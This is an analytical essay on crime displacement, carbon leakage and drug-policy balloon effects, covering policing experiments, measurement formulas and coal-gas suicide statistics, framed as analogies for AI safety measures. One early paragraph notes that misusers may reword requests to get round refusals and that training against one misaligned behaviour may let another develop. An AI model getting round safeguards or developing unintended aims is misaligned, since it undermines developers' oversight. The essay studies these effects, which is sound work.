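# Crime displacement, carbon leakage and balloon effects as analogies for AI safety interventions

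## Displacement, leakage and diffusion: definitions and measurement

Displacement occurs when an intervention blocks a harm and the harm shifts to another place, time, target, method or actor as a result. Criminologists have studied it since the 1970s, chiefly to find out whether a thief stopped by a lock or a patrol gives up or goes elsewhere. Climate economists ask a similar question about carbon emissions, and drug policy researchers ask it about coca fields and smuggling routes. Displacement also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, because many safety measures close one route to a harm and leave others open.

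Car theft in Britain around 1970 is a simple case of displacement. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, agreed with manufacturers that every new car would have a steering lock by 1971. The agreement did not cover cars already on the road. New cars made up 20.9% of the stolen vehicles in a Home Office sample in 1969 and only 5.1% in 1973, so the locks worked. But *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that the risk to older cars nearly doubled over the same years, and that thefts of motor vehicles nationally were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Thieves had apparently kept stealing cars but chosen ones without locks.

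West Germany, by contrast, required a lock on every car, old or new, by the middle of 1962, and motor vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% below those of 1960. (Older accounts give a 63% fall for cars, which Webb traces to a mistake, because the 1960 count included motorcycles and the 1963 count did not.) Some of the thefts may still have shifted to other vehicles. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose steeply until 1980, and the slowest mopeds needed no lock. The statistics are consistent with car thieves turning to mopeds, but also with handlebar locks being easier to break.

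In AI, the counterpart of the car thief is a person who misuses an AI system, meaning that they deliberately use it to cause harm. A safeguard stops or deters misuse, for example through trained refusals, usage monitoring or account bans. A user who meets one can reword the request, try another company's model, or turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, has no human counterpart to the thief. The concern there is that training against one bad behaviour allows another to develop.

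### The ways in which harm moves

The usual list of displacement types comes from the criminologist Thomas Reppetto, who wrote in 1976 that an offender who finds a crime blocked may change the time, place, target, method or type of offence. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies and found examples of each. When Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22%. After London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, but more robbers stood at the screen and threatened to shoot, usually without success. The British car thieves changed their target. Hesseling also points out that the types can combine. A burglar can change neighbourhood, hours and method at the same time, and a researcher who looks for one change at a time may miss the displacement.

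Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth type in 1990, in which the offender changes and the crime stays the same, as when police arrest a drug dealer and someone else takes over the corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, doesn't count this as displacement. It limits the word to changes that offenders themselves make in order to go on offending. That rule is sensible for studying burglars but poor for studying emissions, which can move abroad without any company relocating, as when a steelworks closes and a foreign competitor expands. The wider definition, which includes replacement actors, is the one that applies across fields.

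Displacement estimates also depend a good deal on how broadly the term is defined in other respects. *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (Barnes, 1995) compares the definitions in use. One study of burglars counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day as the one he gave up. At the other extreme, anyone who ever offends again counts. Some young thieves rob convenience stores and never consider burgling a bank, because alarms and vaults made that hopeless before their time. Barnes thinks they could be said to have been displaced, and proposes the term "generational" displacement, but other criminologists reject this usage. Depending on the definition, displacement can be impossible, inevitable or anything in between, so a displacement rate means little until one knows who counted as displaced and over what period.

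### A fixed quantity, or a matter of opportunity

The early worry about displacement rested on a theory that upbringing, poverty or character drives people to offend. If so, the number of people driven to offend determines the amount of crime, and a lock can only change where it happens. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like water that must come out somewhere.

Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, contrast it with two later theories. Routine activity theory holds that the volume of crime depends as much on suitable targets and people who watch over them as on offenders, so removing targets prevents some crime. Rational choice theory falls between this and the earlier view: an offender will switch if another crime offers roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate rise in risk or effort, and otherwise may not bother.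 They illustrate it with motorcycle theft in Germany. Once helmets became compulsory, a thief without one was conspicuous, and motorcycle thefts fell with no substantial shift to cars or bicycles. They guess that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars are harder to steal and that bicycles are less useful for long distances.

Scholars who defend the hydraulic view are surprisingly hard to find. Barnes searched the literature and found the view mostly in works written to refute it. It has persisted among practitioners, however. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (Weisburd and Green, 1995) reports that officers in a Minneapolis patrol experiment commonly remarked that crime was "just moving around the corner". Many of those officers, it adds, also resented being told where to patrol.

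The hydraulic view is sometimes right, though. Where a law caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits, the total can be fixed, and a permit that one emitter leaves unused goes to another. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Researchers therefore have to find out whether each harm has a fixed total, rather than infer it from a general theory of offenders.

### Benefits that spread

In Clarke and Weisburd's view, preoccupation with displacement led researchers to overlook the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, which is a fall in harm beyond the places, people or acts that the intervention targeted. For example, a bus company in the north of England that had a problem with vandals put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet. The company had sent one of the camera buses round the local schools,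 and some well-publicised catches followed. The children knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones.

Clarke and Weisburd use the term deterrence for this mechanism, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. Their other mechanism, discouragement, works through effort and reward. On one British housing estate, burglars broke in for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the coin meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell throughout the estate. While coin meters were everywhere, a burglar could pick a house at random and expect to find money. Once some were replaced, he could no longer count on that, and finding a house worth burgling took more work.

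Deterrence of this kind probably fades sooner than the effect of the missing meters, because it rests on a mistaken belief that offenders can correct by experience, whereas the meters stay missing. It is also unclear how common either mechanism is. Clarke and Weisburd concede that they found all their examples by chance, since nobody had yet set out to measure diffusion. Their cases establish that diffusion happens but not how often.

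### One formula for all the fields

Other fields use different terms for harm that moves. Carbon leakage is a rise in emissions outside a regulated area caused by climate policy inside it, and the leakage rate is that rise divided by the emissions cut inside the area. The balloon effect is the growth of illegal drug production or trafficking in one area after enforcement suppresses it in another, named for the way a balloon bulges in one place when squeezed in another. Economists and drug researchers also use "substitution" to mean switching to another method or product when the first disappears or becomes more expensive.

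All of these fit one piece of arithmetic:

net harm prevented = D × (1 − m·s + b)

The direct reduction, D, is the harm that the intervention prevented where it was aimed. The displacement rate, m, is the harm that moves, counted in acts or units, as a share of D. Relative severity, s, is the harm done by one displaced act divided by the harm the original act would have done. The diffusion of benefits, b, is also expressed as a share of D.

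Suppose a measure prevents 100 offences, 30 reappear elsewhere, and no benefits spread, so that D = 100, m = 0.3 and b = 0. If each displaced offence is half as harmful as the original (s = 0.5), the net gain is 85. If it is just as harmful, the gain is 70. If it is four times as harmful, the gain is −20, so the measure increases total harm even though 70 of the 100 offences were not displaced. The measure breaks even when displaced offences are about 3.3 times as harmful as the originals.

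If all 100 offences are displaced but each becomes half as harmful, the net gain is still equivalent to preventing 50 of them. Barr and Pease distinguished benign from malign displacement with such cases in mind. The displacement rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether an intervention was worthwhile, even when the rate is 100%.

Severity is often the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. In the London post offices, for example, robbers who threatened to shoot through the screen mostly left with nothing, so s was well below one for the post office's financial loss, though it may have been above one for the harm to the cashier who faced the gun.

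Carbon doesn't present this difficulty, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. Relative severity is therefore one, and the leakage rate corresponds to m. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, considers a country that cuts 100 tons while emissions abroad rise by 95. The net cut is five tons, a result few politicians would defend. If emissions abroad rise by 20 or 30 tons, the policy loses a good part of its efficiency but still achieves a large net cut.

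### Putting a number on it

For crime that moves to a new place, the standard measure is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised for burglary schemes. It needs counts from three areas, before and after the intervention. A is the target area, B a surrounding area into which crime would most likely move, and C a control area that shows what crime was doing in general. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

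WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes the general trend. If crime falls by a fifth in both the target and control areas, the ratio A/C does not change, so the fall is not counted as an effect of the scheme.

Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 100 to 70, those in the surrounding area rise from 50 to 55, and the control area stays at 200. The numerator is 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.025, and the denominator is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. The quotient is about −0.17, and the minus sign indicates displacement: for every six crimes the scheme prevented in the target area, one more occurred in the surrounding area. In the formula above, D is 30, m is about 0.17 and, with equal severity and no diffusion, the net gain is 25 crimes prevented. A quotient of zero means no visible spillover, and −1 means that the surrounding area lost as much as the target area gained. Below −1, the scheme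 did more harm than good. Positive values indicate diffusion, and values above 1 mean that the diffusion exceeds the direct effect.

The quotient is unreliable when the direct effect is small. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, applied it to a seven-week police operation in Camden, New Jersey. During the operation, violent crime rose by 7.7% in the target area and by 6.6% in the rest of the city, so the denominator was close to zero. Violent crime in the surrounding area fell by more than half, yet the quotient was −108.5, which would usually be read as enormous displacement into that area. Bowers and Johnson's rule guards against this by stopping the calculation if the target area has not improved relative to the control, because there is then nothing to displace. Ratcliffe and Breen also note that the quotient has no built-in test of statistical significance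 and recommend testing the underlying counts first.

The quotient also shows only the difference between diffusion and displacement. Weisburd and Green warn that if the two are equal they cancel, and the surrounding area appears unaffected. This cancellation does not distort the net result when displaced acts are as harmful as the originals, but it can when their severity differs. If m and b are both 0.3, the count in the surrounding area stays flat. But if the displaced acts are four times as severe as the originals, preventing 100 offences in the target area yields a net gain equivalent to preventing only 10.

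### Why displacement is easy to miss

These measurements assume that the researcher drew the right boundaries. A surrounding area that is too wide takes in crime unrelated to the scheme, while one that is too narrow lets displaced crime reach the control area, where it goes uncounted as displacement and also makes the target area look better by comparison. If ten more crimes move in the worked example, this time into the control area, its count rises from 200 to 210. Half of the prevented crimes have now reappeared elsewhere, but the quotient shrinks from −0.17 to −0.07. The right area also may not be next door. Ratcliffe and Breen observe that an offender who leaves one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another.

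Low statistical power is a more ordinary and perhaps worse problem. The Minneapolis experiment sent extra patrols to small clusters of addresses that generated many emergency calls. At one cluster, calls fell by 49 in a year. The two blocks around it produced 1,116 calls. If all 49 had moved there, that total would have risen by 4.4%, which is hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. Weisburd and Green looked at 20 such clusters and found that the areas surrounding nine of them overlapped. They conclude that studies of this type are biased towards finding no displacement, partly because their designers reasonably put their resources into detecting the direct effect.

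Evaluations can also miss displacement that happens after a delay. A committed offender who loses his usual method needs time to scout new territory or learn a new skill, and an evaluation that ends after a few weeks will record him as having stopped. Researchers also look for some kinds of displacement far more than others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a review of 102 evaluations that checked for displacement 572 times. Of those checks, 47% concerned place, 9% method and 5% time. Researchers checked least often for shifts in time but found them at the highest rate, in 11 of 31 checks. That rate is not very reliable, because the cases are few and researchers are likely to look where they already suspect something, but it gives no reason to think that the neglected types are rare.

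Some harm moves into acts that nobody counts. Pease imagined burglars scattering after a crackdown, with some turning to robbery near home and others to cheque fraud or drug dealing. All of the crime might have moved without any single statistic showing it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions internet fraud, which is hard to detect, and shoplifting, which shops seldom report. An intervention can also change how much of the crime is recorded. Recorded drug crime in the Camden target area rose by 81% during the operation, and Ratcliffe and Breen thought this was mainly because more officers were there to find it.

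For these reasons Barr and Pease held that no study could ever prove the absence of total displacement. They are logically right, but the real rate need not be higher than the measured one, because a rise in crime elsewhere can have other causes. In Britain, thefts from inside cars roughly doubled during the 1980s while thefts of cars levelled off. This looks much like thieves adapting to steering locks, and Webb allows that some may have done so. But over the same decade victims also became more willing to report thefts from cars, and more cars had a stereo worth stealing.

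## Policing places: does street crime move around the corner?

Police patrols are a natural test of whether crime moves from place to place, because a patrol makes one street riskier for offenders and leaves the next street much as it was. In hot spots policing, a force concentrates patrols or other work on the few addresses, corners or street segments (stretches between two intersections) with the most crime. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2% of Bogotá's street segments accounted for every murder in the city from 2012 to 2015 and a quarter of all other reported crime, but received only about 10% of patrol time. If crime merely moves from such streets to nearby ones, extra patrols do little except change who the victims are.

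### Why an offender may not move

Suppose a man robs pedestrians on a busy street. In arbitrary units, a robbery there is worth 100 to him and the risk of arrest takes away 40, leaving him 60 ahead. On a quieter street nearby, a robbery would be worth 70 at the same risk, and the effort of going there would take away another 10, leaving him 20 ahead. He stays on the busy street. Then the police increase patrols there until the risk takes away 110. Robbing people on the busy street would now leave him 10 behind, so he moves to the quieter street, where he is still 20 ahead. If a robbery there had been worth only 45, moving would have left him 5 worse off than doing nothing, and he would have stopped robbing people.

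So crime moves only if the patrols make the original street worse for offenders than another street, and the other street is still better than not offending. Often it isn't, partly because offenders know few places. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, explain that offenders come across opportunities during their daily routines, so a robber mostly knows the streets he already uses. Success also draws him back to them. Zens, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors*, point out that he has learned which targets are there and that nobody protects them, and in a new area he would have to learn this again.

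Good places to commit crimes are also scarce. Braga and colleagues describe an ideal corner for selling drugs as badly lit, with an abandoned building where dealers can hide their stock and a main road nearby that brings a steady flow of customers. The next corner may have none of these. Moving would also take some effort, since regular customers would have to find the dealer again and another dealer might object.

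Other offences involve no plan that could be carried out elsewhere. The mayor's office in Bogotá estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights, 12% were contract killings and 5% were violent robberies. A contract killer deterred by a patrol can come back the next day, but a patrol that stops a fight outside a bar has probably prevented it altogether, because nobody had planned it.

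Blattman and colleagues argue that if patrols at a few places reduce total crime in a city, at least one of these must be true: the profits of crime are concentrated in a few places, some offenders resist moving, a higher risk in a few places deters people from crime in general, or most crimes have no lasting motive. But which of these are true could vary by offence.

### Why crime may fall nearby as well

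Real offenders seldom know exactly where extra patrols stop, as the robber in the example did. Suppose he notices more police on the busy street and assumes that they cover the quieter street too, so he puts the risk there at 75 instead of 40. Moving would now leave him 15 worse off, so he stays away. A second robber, who has always worked on the quieter street and doesn't have to move, makes the same assumption. He used to come out 30 ahead and now expects to lose 5. If he stops, crime falls on a street that the police did not target.

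This is the deterrence mechanism that Clarke and Weisburd illustrated with the cameras on a few buses. It depends on offenders being unsure how far an intervention reaches, so it weakens if the police make the boundary obvious. Arrests can spread benefits without this uncertainty. Zens and colleagues note that if the police arrest someone who also committed crimes on the surrounding streets, crime should fall there too.

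### What the reviews counted

The widest review, by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers in 2009, covered 102 evaluations of many kinds of crime prevention besides policing. About a quarter of the checks found signs of displacement, and about as many found signs of diffusion.

The first of these figures is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. For example, four schemes might each prevent 100 crimes. If 20 crimes reappear nearby in one scheme and none do in the other three, displacement has occurred in 25% of the schemes, but only 5% of the prevented crime has moved. If 40 crimes reappear in every scheme but only one evaluation is large enough to detect them, the review still records displacement in 25% of cases, although 40% of the prevented crime has moved. Crime may also have moved in the half of the checks that found neither effect. Some of those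 studies were probably too small to detect it, and in others the two effects may have cancelled out.

In the meta-analysis *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled the effect sizes from 16 studies. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. The average change in the surrounding areas was not statistically significant, though it leaned towards diffusion of benefits, with crime falling there too.

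Such studies deal with very small places, and displacement might look different across a whole district. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) therefore reviewed 43 studies of interventions in areas larger than hot spots, none of which was a randomised experiment. In the 20 that allowed a meta-analysis, crime fell in the target areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

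Braga and colleagues assembled the largest set of hot spots studies, with 65 studies containing 78 separate tests. Of the 65 studies, 27 were randomised. Sixty-two of the 78 tests reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. Forty tests allowed the reviewers to calculate an effect on the surrounding area, and of these 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11 was statistically significant, from a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia. The patrols reduced violent street crime by 23%, and some crime moved nearby, though less than the patrols had prevented.

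The average standardised effect size was 0.132 in the target areas and 0.086, in the direction of diffusion, in the areas around them. For studies that report plain crime counts, the reviewers' conversion formula makes these equivalent to falls of about 21% and about 14% relative to control areas. The percentages alone are not enough to calculate what share of the benefit spread, because the surrounding area is often bigger than the hot spot, so 14% of its crime could be more or less than 21% of the crime in the hot spot.

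There are some reasons to discount the result. Thirty-two of the 78 tests didn't measure displacement or diffusion, and most of the rest covered only the adjacent blocks. Published articles reported a much larger average effect on crime in the target areas than unpublished papers, theses and official reports did (0.200 against 0.060), which suggests that successful results are more likely to be published. Braga also discloses that he had run three of the evaluations, and that it might be uncomfortable for him to report results that contradict them. Still, if displacement onto adjacent blocks were usually large, it is hard to see how 29 of 40 tests could have pointed towards diffusion instead.

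### Jersey City: looking for the offenders

Most evaluations treat displacement as a side issue, but Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) made it their main question in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, concentrated on one location known for street prostitution and another known for drug crime, and the researchers tracked what happened one and two blocks away.

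According to Braga and colleagues' summary, crime fell by 45% at the prostitution site and by 58% at the drug site. It also fell in the surrounding blocks, with effect sizes of 0.395 around the prostitution site and 0.124 around the drug site, both above the average for such studies.

The researchers also did ethnographic fieldwork and interviewed arrested offenders. This was perhaps the most useful part of the design. Crime two blocks away might fall because offenders have stopped or because they have gone to the other side of the city, and an interviewer can ask them which. The interviews and fieldwork supported the conclusion that offenders had not moved from the target sites into the surrounding areas.

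The study is weaker evidence about other crimes. It originally had a third site, chosen for burglary, but the researchers dropped it when they found that the police were not giving it enough attention. Burglary would have been a harder test, because a burglar can move without losing customers, while someone selling sex or drugs has to bring the buyers along. The study's conclusion is limited to such market-based crimes. It also had only two sites, which were not chosen at random, and it compared them with the rest of the city.

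### Bogotá: small changes on many streets

The strongest evidence against an optimistic reading of the reviews comes from an experiment in Bogotá, far larger than any other on hot spots policing. A new mayor took office in January 2016 after promising to target the 750 streets with the most crime, and Blattman and colleagues persuaded the city to turn the policy into an experiment. From 1,919 street segments with high or moderate crime, the city chose 756 at random for extra patrols. It also chose 201 for better municipal services, such as street lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 segments received both.

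The extra policing lasted eight months. Segments in the control group received about 92 minutes of patrol time a day, and those chosen for more policing received another 77. The city hired no new officers. Each patrol covered about 130 segments, at most two of them in the programme, so the other segments each lost only about a minute a day.

The two programmes had modest effects on the target streets. Segments without extra attention averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. Extra policing reduced this by an estimated 13% and better services by 18%, but neither figure was statistically significant. Together, the programmes prevented about 101 reported crimes on those streets.

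To measure displacement, the researchers compared segments within 250 metres of a target street with segments farther away. Because high-crime streets cluster in the centre of the city, a central street will be close to some target street under almost any random draw, while a street on the outskirts may almost never be. In a simple comparison, the higher crime of the centre would therefore look like displacement. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each segment based on its chance of ending up near a target. They then simulated the random draw thousands of times to see how often an effect as large as the observed one would appear by chance. Without these corrections, displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

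With them, extra policing added about 0.017 reported crimes to each nearby segment, or one crime for every 59 segments. Residents would not notice an increase that small, but across 52,095 segments it came to 872 crimes. Municipal services added an estimated 42 more. Subtracting the 101 crimes prevented leaves a net increase of 813, or about 2% of reported crime in the city.

| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated change in the city | 95% confidence interval |
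|---|---|---|
| All crimes | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crimes | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crimes | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −176 to +56 |

All four intervals include zero, so the experiment did not establish that crime rose. It is more informative about how much crime could have fallen. Blattman and colleagues conclude that the programme did not cut total crime by more than 2–3%, and the published version of the paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit at 2%. Even a reduction of that size would be disappointing for a programme that nearly doubled patrol time on hundreds of streets.

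Taken literally, the central estimate implies that for every crime prevented on a target street, about nine more occurred nearby. Displacement alone can hardly explain that, since a robbery that moves is still one robbery. The direct effect may have been larger than it appeared, but it seems more likely that much of the increase nearby is statistical noise. The total comes from multiplying a very small effect per segment by a very large number of segments, so an error of 0.01 crimes per segment would change it by more than 500. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large citywide benefit, but it measures the displacement rate poorly.

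The contrast between property crime and violent crime is somewhat firmer. A gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The contrast also makes sense given the motives, because a phone thief still wants money after he sees a patrol, whereas two drunk men separated by a patrol may not want to fight again the next day. The 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults would be a fall of about 5% in these crimes. If that estimate is right, a city might reasonably accept some extra theft in exchange, because the displaced crimes may have been less severe than those prevented. By the formula for net harm, the city could then be better off even if the number of crimes rose.

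Braga and colleagues included an earlier version of the experiment in their review and criticised it on two grounds. First, some target and control streets were next to each other, so the programme could have affected both. The Bogotá design reduces this problem by separating control streets near a target from those farther away. Second, the crime data mixed violent and property offences, for example by including robberies but leaving out burglaries. By 2019 the Bogotá researchers had obtained police data on burglary and shoplifting. But most victims in Bogotá don't report crimes, and the estimates for nearby streets use only reported crime.

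In Bogotá, the estimates for property crime lean towards displacement to nearby streets rather than diffusion, even though offenders had little way of knowing where the extra patrols ended, because the city didn't announce which streets it was targeting. Perhaps thieves could see where the police were at any given moment. Arrests also didn't rise on the target streets, so there was no reason to expect fewer active offenders nearby.

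### Fortaleza: roadblocks that come and go

Police in Fortaleza, a large city in north-eastern Brazil, relied much more deliberately on surprise. In operations that Brazilians call blitzes, officers close a street segment for five or six hours, stop about 100 vehicles, and look for drunk drivers, invalid papers, drugs and weapons. They vary the places and times so that drivers feel they could meet a roadblock anywhere. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, studied 3,423 of these operations from 2012 and 2013. They compared crime in small areas with and without a blitz, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week.

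Violent crime was 35% lower during a police blitz. Immediately afterwards it was 6% higher than usual, which is consistent with some offenders waiting for the police to leave. Two to three days later it was lower than usual, and over the whole period this delayed fall cancelled the rise. The researchers found no displacement to other streets within 1.5 kilometres. They think the short, visible and unpredictable operations left offenders unsure where and when it was safe to offend.

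This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it against an alternative such as equally intense roadblocks on a fixed schedule. The police also did not choose the sites at random. Carvalho and Guerra argue that this is not a serious problem, because the blitzes were aimed at traffic offences and did not follow rises in crime.

A more basic difficulty is that there was little crime to displace. The data contain 68,243 violent crimes over two years in a city divided into 2,562 cells, an average of one crime per cell every four weeks. At that rate, a six-hour blitz that cuts violent crime by 35% prevents about 0.003 crimes, and all 3,423 blitzes together prevent roughly ten. The police presumably picked streets with more crime than average, so the true number could be several times higher. But even a hundred displaced crimes would be very hard to detect when spread over two years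 and all the streets within 1.5 kilometres of the blitzes.

Carvalho and Guerra also cite a 2024 evaluation by Smith, Tillyer and Tregle of a hot spot programme in Dallas. The evaluation is useful because the city planned to run the programme for three to five years instead of a few months. Violent crime in the target hot spots fell by an average of 11% in the first year, and the evaluators found no displacement to other places.

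### Why the studies disagree

Zens and colleagues consider the literature inconclusive and think it cannot rule out either harmful or beneficial effects on nearby streets. This is partly because displaced crime is harder to detect as it spreads out. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gives an example in a set of slides, *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*. Patrols stop all eight crimes in a hot spot, but each one moves to a different neighbouring area. The fall from eight to zero is easy to detect, but a rise of one crime in each of eight areas probably isn't, so a researcher would report complete success and no displacement even though the total had not changed.

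The typical hot spots study covers fewer than 30 target places and checks for displacement one or two blocks away. The Bogotá study covered hundreds of target streets and checked up to 250 metres away, which gave it a better chance of detecting displacement that was thinly spread. Some earlier studies also checked for displacement after the extra policing had ended, when offenders may have already gone back to their old streets.

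The choice of statistical method also affects the results from a single dataset. In their main analysis, Blattman and colleagues checked only whether a segment had any target street within 250 metres. When they counted the nearby target streets instead, the apparent increase in crime from extra policing disappeared. When they assumed that the effect faded gradually with distance, an increase reappeared but was well within the range of chance. Theory gives little guidance on which method to use, because a thief might prefer a promising street several hundred metres away to the one next door.

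Blattman and colleagues in turn doubt the precision of the earlier studies. Of 13 estimates of nearby effects in a previous version of the review by Braga and colleagues, eight had p-values below 0.001, meaning chance alone would very rarely produce such results. The Bogotá study never reached that level of precision, even with many times more streets. They suspect that the small studies understated their uncertainty, which would make the pooled average look more certain than it is.

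The two sides' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, however. The average nearby effect in that earlier review was a fall of 0.104 standard deviations. In Bogotá, the 90% confidence interval for extra policing runs from a fall of 0.110 to a rise of 0.124, which just includes the American average. The Bogotá result makes diffusion on that scale look unlikely there, but does not exclude it.

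Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between crimes. In another large Colombian experiment, Collazos, García and colleagues identified 967 hot spot segments in Medellín and randomly chose 384 of them for six months of extra patrols (*Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*). According to Tobón, car thefts on those segments fell by about 56%, car thefts in nearby hot spots fell too, and the citywide total dropped by about 11%. The patrols had no direct effect on other crimes.

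Car thieves usually have a lasting motive, so motive alone cannot explain why car theft didn't move. Tobón suggests that the distribution of targets also matters. Preventing a crime at one place should prevent it altogether if the crime has no lasting motive, as with most homicides in Bogotá. Offenders have nowhere comparable to go if their motive lasts but good targets are concentrated in a few places, as he thinks was true of car theft in Medellín. Displacement is likely when the motive lasts and similar targets are everywhere, as with property crime in Bogotá.

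Tobón devised this scheme after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other cities. Jersey City fits reasonably well, because sex workers and drug dealers have a lasting motive but depend on places where customers know to look for them. So does a foot-patrol operation in Newark, New Jersey, which Braga and colleagues include in their review. Shootings and aggravated assaults fell in the surrounding blocks and during the hours when the extra patrols were off duty, while robbery shifted to nearby blocks and to those hours.

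An experiment in Mesa, Arizona, fits Tobón's account less well. Police there checked number plates along high-crime routes, and the signs of displacement on adjacent routes were for disorder and crimes against the person, which he would expect to be among the offences least likely to move.

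## Removing a method: coal gas, OxyContin and the choice of a substitute

Some measures remove a method everywhere at once, unlike a police patrol, which leaves an offender's usual methods available on the next street. People can then continue only by switching to another method, and the share who do so varies widely. When carbon monoxide was removed from British household gas, most of the people who would have used the gas to end their lives apparently did not turn to another method. When the American manufacturer of OxyContin made the widely misused painkiller harder to abuse, heroin deaths appear to have risen by about as much as painkiller deaths fell.

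### British gas and the suicide rate

Around 1960 most British homes used gas made from coal. This gas contained carbon monoxide and was the most common means of suicide in England and Wales. The gas industry then moved to cheaper manufacturing processes and later to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. It did this to save money, not to prevent suicide, so the timing of the change did not depend on the suicide rate. That makes it a good natural experiment.

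Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide became more common in most other European countries. Gas accounted for just over 40% of the deaths in 1963 (roughly 2,350) and almost none in 1975. Suicides by all other methods therefore rose by only about 300, or one for every seven or eight gas deaths that no longer occurred.

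The estimate depends on the years one compares. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, gives figures for 1962–63 and 1970–71 in which the fall in the overall suicide rate was 92% as large as the fall in the gas rate, so other methods offset only 8% of the gain. But in another comparison in the review, suicide by other methods was 28% more common after the change than before. Other methods initially made up more than half of all suicides, so a rise of that size would offset about 40% of the gain, which still leaves most of it.

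These figures count only deaths. Some people may have attempted suicide by another method and survived, and mortality statistics do not separate them from people who made no attempt. In the net-harm formula, the displacement rate could therefore have been higher than the deaths suggest if relative severity was low.

### Why most people did not switch

Clarke and Mayhew took the British figures as evidence that opportunity can determine whether an act happens at all, as well as how. If suicide were simply the result of a settled wish to die, removing one method should have made little difference, since others remained. Clarke and Mayhew were criminologists, interested partly in what the figures implied for crime.

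*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) helps to explain this with the concept of "choice-structuring properties". These are the opportunities, costs and benefits of a type of crime, and they determine whether a particular person finds it acceptable. Two methods can lead to the same result and still be poor substitutes for each other, because one takes more planning or involves something the person is unwilling to do. Hesseling therefore expects offenders to switch mainly to targets they already know or to crimes that share these properties with the original. The German motorcycle thieves who did not take up stealing cars or bicycles would be an example.

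Household gas was already in the home, so a person in crisis needed no preparation to use it. The alternatives differed in ways that mattered to many people. Suicidal crises are often short, and someone who gets through one may never have another. A delay can therefore prevent a suicide permanently, while the same delay would only inconvenience a burglar.

The reasoning is circular if researchers see that people did not switch and conclude from this that the methods must have had different properties. The concept is testable only if they list the relevant properties beforehand and predict which substitutes people will accept.

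Cases in which a method became more common give some independent support. If people merely chose among methods, a newly popular method should replace older ones and leave the total unchanged. *Suicide epidemics* examines three periods in which one type of method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. It counts men and women separately, and the overall suicide rate rose in five of the six resulting groups. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by the spreading type of method rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9.

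### Other explanations for the British fall

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) considered explanations other than less toxic gas for the fall in suicide in the 1960s, including a revision of the international system for classifying causes of death and the possibility that coroners were recording suicides as accidents. But gas suicides had fallen in every group by age and sex, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. A general improvement in psychiatric care or living conditions should also have reduced suicide by other methods, but in some groups those suicides increased.

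In Scotland, the gas suicide rate fell by 4.0 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but the overall rate fell by only 0.9. At face value, suicides by other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall. The Netherlands also saw a smaller benefit than England and Wales. In a follow-up article, *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that suicides by other methods had been rising in both countries for unrelated reasons, and that this rise hid the effect of the safer gas.

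That could be special pleading, but figures from Northern Ireland show that such coincidences happen. Gas suicides there fell from 2.06 per 100,000 in 1964 to zero in 1988, while the rate for other methods rose by about 6.3 per 100,000. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, that would explain only about a third of the rise.

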